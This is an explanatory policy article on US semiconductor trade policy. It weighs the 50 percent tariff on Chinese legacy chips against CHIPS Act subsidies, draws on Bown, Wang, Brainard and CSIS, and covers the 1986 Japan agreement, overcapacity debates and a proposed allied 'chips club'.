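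Bown models his proposal on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty under which countries exchanged tariff cuts of roughly equal value. He would have the United States and China exchange reductions in their market dominance instead. In a hypothetical exchange, China might accept new rare earth producers abroad while the United States accepted new suppliers of chipmaking equipment. Each would lose some power to cut off the other's supplies, so neither would have to give up its leverage first.

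The abstracts of the two papers mention neither the 50 percent chip tariff nor the December 2024 investigation. One can infer from Bown's proposal in the second paper that a tariff meant to reduce reliance on Chinese chips is one of the uncoordinated steps the two governments could negotiate over, but he has not published a view on what the chip tariff should be in such a deal.

The proposal also depends on China letting its customers find other suppliers. In the interview with Krugman, Bown said China was trying to prevent this.

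## Whether tariffs can protect the CHIPS Act's investments

Lael Brainard, who directed Biden's National Economic Council, made the fullest case that the 50 percent tariff would protect CHIPS Act factories. In a speech on 16 May 2024, published by the White House, she said that investment "must be paired with trade enforcement".

Brainard argued that Chinese firms could sell at or below cost because government policy kept their capital, labour and energy costs low. Their low prices would discourage private investment elsewhere and could undercut plants that the United States had just subsidised. She cited estimates that China could make about a third of the world's legacy chips within three years. China already had about twice as much capacity for 50- to 180-nanometre chips as the next largest producer.

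Brainard said the tariff would guard against "a surge of Chinese imports". Direct US imports of Chinese chips had fallen by about half in volume after 2018, so the tariff was a precaution against a future surge. How much it could help the subsidised plants depends on what they make and where they sell it.

### What the CHIPS Act pays for

Congress set aside $2 billion of the CHIPS Act's $39 billion in manufacturing incentives for legacy chips, or about 5 percent. Bown and Wang argue that because margins are so thin, China's state-supported plants make unsubsidised production uncompetitive. They warn that this could create a new geographic concentration of supply.

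The $2 billion was a minimum. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo intended to spend more, according to *Evaluating Chip Overcapacity and the Transatlantic Trade Tool Kit*, a 2024 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The first three awards were $35 million for the defence contractor BAE Systems, $162 million for Microchip Technology and $1.5 billion for GlobalFoundries, whose award also covered current-generation chips. Intel was then promised $8.5 billion for several leading-edge projects.

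A tariff on Chinese chips does little to protect a leading-edge plant because its main competitors are not in China. Bown and Wang cite a 2021 industry estimate that Taiwan's TSMC made 92 percent of the world's chips below 10 nanometres and South Korea's Samsung made the other 8 percent. Brainard's argument therefore applies mainly to the smaller share of CHIPS Act money that went to legacy chips.

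Even there, the government paid for few new factories. Two former officials of the CHIPS office, chief economist Dan Kim and director of economic security Hassan Khan, explained why in Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS* (2025). Many owners of existing legacy plants paid off their equipment years ago, so they can charge less than the owner of a new plant, who must still recover its construction costs. Kim said some applicants would have needed the government to cover 60 or 70 percent of a project to break even. The office had told companies to expect grants of 5 to 15 percent on top of the 25 percent tax credit.

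Khan had expected more proposals for large new plants making legacy chips. Many companies instead asked for help modernising old plants, such as a GlobalFoundries site in Vermont. He thought these upgrades would probably give the United States enough capacity for critical uses, but not a large share of world production.

### How a subsidy and a tariff differ

A subsidy lowers a plant's costs wherever it sells its chips, while a tariff only raises the price of competing imports in the country that imposes it.

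Suppose an American plant spends $1.50 to make a chip that a Chinese company sells for $1.00. The gap matches a 2020 estimate by the Semiconductor Industry Association, cited by Bown and Wang, that running a plant costs up to 50 percent more in the United States than in China. They caution that the association is not a neutral observer. Suppose also that half of the American cost, 75 cents, goes to building and equipping the plant, and that the government pays 35 percent of this. The subsidy then saves the plant about 26 cents per chip.

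| Policy | Cost of the American chip | Price of the Chinese chip in the US | Price of the Chinese chip elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1.50 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Subsidy only | $1.24 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 50 percent tariff only | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| Both | $1.24 | $1.50 | $1.00 |

With both policies, the American plant can undercut its Chinese competitor in the United States but still loses to it abroad. The subsidy would have to cover two-thirds of the construction cost for the plant to match the Chinese price everywhere. The figures in the example are invented, but that share is close to what Kim said some applicants needed.

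The foreign market matters because chip plants have high fixed costs and need to sell in volume. Kim estimated that even shutting Chinese chips out of the United States completely would cover only about 25 percent of the world market. He said he knew of no mechanism for containing an oversupply within China.

The example also makes the tariff look more effective than it is, for two reasons. It assumes that American buyers import the chip separately, when many Chinese chips arrive inside finished products and avoid the duty. It also leaves out other foreign producers. The Section 301 tariff does not apply to Taiwanese or Japanese chips, so a buyer who gives up a Chinese supplier may not choose an American one.

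Taxpayers fund the CHIPS Act subsidies, while companies that buy chips pay more under the tariff. A company deciding whether to build a plant must also consider how long each policy will last. A grant is hard to take back once the plant is running, but a president can lower a tariff in a trade deal long before the plant has paid for itself.

### The 1986 agreement with Japan

The United States has tried before to help its chipmakers by raising the price of foreign chips. In 1986, Japan accepted limits on its chip exports to the United States and other countries. It also agreed to import more chips, with the goal of US firms supplying 20 percent of its market by 1992. When Japan missed its goals, the United States imposed tariffs on Japanese goods, including computers and televisions that contained chips.

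The Taiwanese and South Korean firms that benefited from the higher prices also had help from their own governments. TSMC started in 1987 with $100 million from the Taiwanese government to help it build a plant. In South Korea, Samsung and Hyundai received subsidised credit and by 2000 were among the world's ten largest chip companies.

US companies then sought protection from the newcomers. Micron had licensed technology to Samsung in the early 1980s. It filed an antidumping case against Samsung in 1992 and won duties on Taiwanese chips in 1997. By the early 2000s, four companies dominated the memory chip market. Three of them, Samsung, Hynix and Infineon, pleaded guilty to price fixing in 2004 and 2005.

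Bown and Wang use this history to warn about the 2022 export controls, not the 50 percent tariff. The history applies only partly to the tariff. The 1986 agreement raised prices in many countries, which gave new producers a large market to enter, whereas the tariff raises prices only in the United States. The 25 percent tariff of 2018 did not bring in enough new suppliers to replace the lost Chinese chips. In both cases, though, higher prices help every producer outside the targeted country, including those the policy was not meant to help.

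Unlike China today, Japan also depended on the United States for military protection, which Bown and Wang say partly explains why Washington could press its ally so hard.

### If everyone builds too much

Brainard described overcapacity as a Chinese problem, but Bown and Wang say it could result from subsidies around the world. Japan gave TSMC more than $3 billion for a plant on Kyushu, and Germany promised it €5 billion for one in Dresden. The United States, Europe and Japan have made modest efforts to coordinate their subsidies, but nobody is coordinating with China.

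CSIS notes that chip plants often keep producing when demand falls, which pushes prices down further. Each company has reason to do this because, once it has built a plant, it can reduce its losses by selling at any price above the cost of running the plant, even if it never recovers the cost of construction.

Bown and Wang leave open whether governments will think it worthwhile for taxpayers to cover the losses from a chip surplus. A government that refused could let plants close, which would hurt their owners and workers, or restrict imports, which would make chip buyers pay more. A tariff on Chinese chips would not help much if the surplus came from subsidised plants in Japan, Germany or the United States.

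### Are China's subsidies exceptional?

The case for the tariff assumes that China supports its chip industry in a way other countries do not. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) find in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* that China spends heavily but is not an outlier once they account for the size of its market.

They reached this result in two ways. First, they used text analysis to search an international database of trade measures, found 58 policies supporting chip manufacturing in 17 countries between 2010 and 2022, and estimated how much governments had spent or planned to spend on each. Second, they built an economic model of the industry with company data from 2004 to 2019. The model estimates what each product should cost to make, and they treat an unexplained cost advantage shared by a country's firms as a sign of subsidies.

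The first method is weakest for China, where provinces design and pay for much of the support. The database gives a value for only one Chinese programme, the Big Fund, so Goldberg and colleagues add a Chinese research firm's figures for provincial spending. They do not know how the firm compiled these figures or whether it counted some of the money twice, and they warn readers to treat the figures as rough approximations. The model avoids this problem, but its data end before most of the expansion that worried the Biden administration.

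Adjusting for market size is a reasonable way to judge whether China subsidises more intensively than other countries, but it is less useful for judging the effect on competitors. If two countries each spend 5 percent of the value of their chip markets on subsidies, the one with a $200 billion market spends $10 billion and the one with a $20 billion market spends $1 billion. The larger sum can pay for ten times as much new capacity.

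Goldberg and colleagues also suggest that foreign subsidies don't always harm other countries. They find that chipmakers learn from production in other countries, so a subsidy in one place can lower costs elsewhere. They add that this depends on companies choosing to share knowledge across borders. If companies stop sharing, foreign rivals lose sales and gain little in return, although chip buyers may still benefit from lower prices.

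### Is there overcapacity in legacy chips?

Analysts also disagree about whether China has too many legacy-chip plants. In 2024 CSIS found no consensus among the industry leaders and officials it consulted. China planned to open 18 plants that year and increase its capacity by 13 percent, but its own manufacturers might use most of the additional chips. The question is harder to settle with trade data because customs codes do not clearly separate legacy chips from advanced ones.

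More recent evidence suggests that China's chipmaking capacity has grown rapidly without leaving many plants idle. Kilcrease and Gertz (2026), in *Public Comments Submitted in Response to USTR Initiation of Section 301 Investigations*, report that China's main chipmakers use about as much of their capacity as is normal in the industry. Kilcrease and Gertz, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, also report that China's capacity for legacy chips has roughly doubled since 2015 and that China accounts for more than half of planned expansion worldwide.

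Overcapacity in Brainard's sense can exist even when plants are busy, because a plant can run at full capacity and sell its chips at a loss. But busy plants pose a difficulty for the investigation Kilcrease and Gertz were responding to, because USTR defined structural excess capacity there as underused capacity sustained by government intervention. Kilcrease and Gertz argue that China's growing market share would be a problem even if the definition did not fit. They write that Chinese electric vehicle and solar panel companies took control of their home market before expanding abroad.

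### Subsidies for security and the missing buyers

In June 2026 Bown told EconoFact that economists used to ask whether a subsidy made an industry more productive. He argued that China uses subsidies to buy market share, often at the expense of more productive foreign companies, so other governments also have to ask whether their own subsidies can preserve enough market share to avoid dependence on China.

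This standard is more favourable to the CHIPS Act than the older one, because a plant can be worth having even if it costs more than its foreign competitors. The standard could also justify a tariff that raises costs, but Bown was discussing subsidies and did not mention the chip tariff. He also warned that companies put effort into winning subsidies and often know more than officials about what they can achieve.

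Bown thought the Act's investment tax credits had worked well in encouraging companies to build or expand US plants. He said its weakness was demand. TSMC, Intel and Samsung now have US plants that can make leading-edge chips, but designers such as Nvidia and AMD still choose TSMC because the policy gave them too little reason to try another manufacturer.

Soumaya Keynes put the point more bluntly in an interview with *Fortune*, saying the government "didn't force anyone else" to buy Intel's chips (Lichtenberg 2026, *The definitive guide to trade wars just dropped*). China, by contrast, created customers for its electric vehicles and batteries through local-content rules and state purchasing. The United States once did something similar for chips, with the Defense Department and NASA accounting for roughly half of US demand in the industry's early years. The Trump administration has raised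 the CHIPS tax credit from 25 to 35 percent, but this again helps companies that build plants rather than those that buy chips.

Kim told Stratechery that the CHIPS office required applicants to show who would buy their chips, and that officials contacted some of those buyers. Hearing that the government was willing to fund a supplier often reassured them. But Khan said a chip designer might have to spend at least $500 million to try a new manufacturer, and would have to justify that to shareholders. Kim suggested a tax credit for companies that use a US plant when they otherwise would not.

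Even the Chinese government has trouble directing demand for chips. Bown told EconoFact that Huawei, which cannot buy restricted Western chips, mostly uses Chinese ones. Oppo and Vivo, Chinese phone makers that compete abroad, still rely mainly on Western technology, though the government urges them to buy domestic chips. The evidence comes from TechInsights, which takes products apart to see what is inside.

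Bown interviewed Kim, who now works at TechInsights, on *Trade Talks* in April 2026. The episode, *America's semiconductor policy and the AI race with China*, covered CHIPS Act subsidies, tariffs and export controls. Having Kim as a guest does not mean Bown endorses the proposals Kim made in the Stratechery interview.

Keynes told EconoFact that there may be cases for using tariffs as a "demand signal" to persuade companies to move their supply chains, but that trade can take another route if governments design the tariffs badly. The 50 percent chip tariff is a weak signal because it gives companies a reason to avoid importing chips directly from China, but no particular reason to buy them from a plant that the CHIPS Act supports.

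### A buyers' club

Kilcrease and Gertz propose a broader alternative, a "chips club" of the United States and its allies. They consider the 50 percent tariff largely ineffective because the United States imports so few chips directly from China. They also argue that when one country raises tariffs, Chinese goods move to other markets, where US exporters must compete with them.

Members of the club would keep Chinese legacy chips out of government purchases and could restrict them in critical infrastructure. They would also agree on a common tariff, including a charge on Chinese chips inside finished products, and let each other's chips in duty-free. Governments directly buy only about 1 percent of all chips, so the club would have to rely heavily on the common tariff.

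The main advantage of a common tariff over a US tariff is that it would cover more of the world market. The United States accounts for about 25 percent of final chip consumption and the European Union for another 20 percent. In the earlier example, the American plant with costs of $1.24 would be protected from the $1.00 Chinese chip in 45 percent of the market instead of 25 percent, and in more if Japan joined. A common tariff would also address the risk, raised by CSIS in 2024, that a US tariff could push Chinese chips into allied countries and undercut the plants those countries were subsidising.

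The club would provide some of the coordination that Bown and Wang found lacking. Members would have to tell each other about their subsidies, and could impose duties on chips from plants whose subsidies had not been disclosed. China would remain outside, so the club could not prevent a worldwide surplus. Manufacturers in member countries would also pay more for chips than competitors elsewhere, which could hurt their exports.

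Getting allies to join may be the hardest part. Kilcrease and Gertz point to European efforts to favour European suppliers, especially in defence. Keynes told EconoFact that most countries want to keep trading with both the United States and China, and doubted they would build a shared tariff wall.

Bown has not publicly endorsed the chips club, but he favours working with allies. He told Krugman that dealing with US tariffs and investment demands takes up time that Europe, Canada, Japan and South Korea could otherwise spend moving supply chains out of China.
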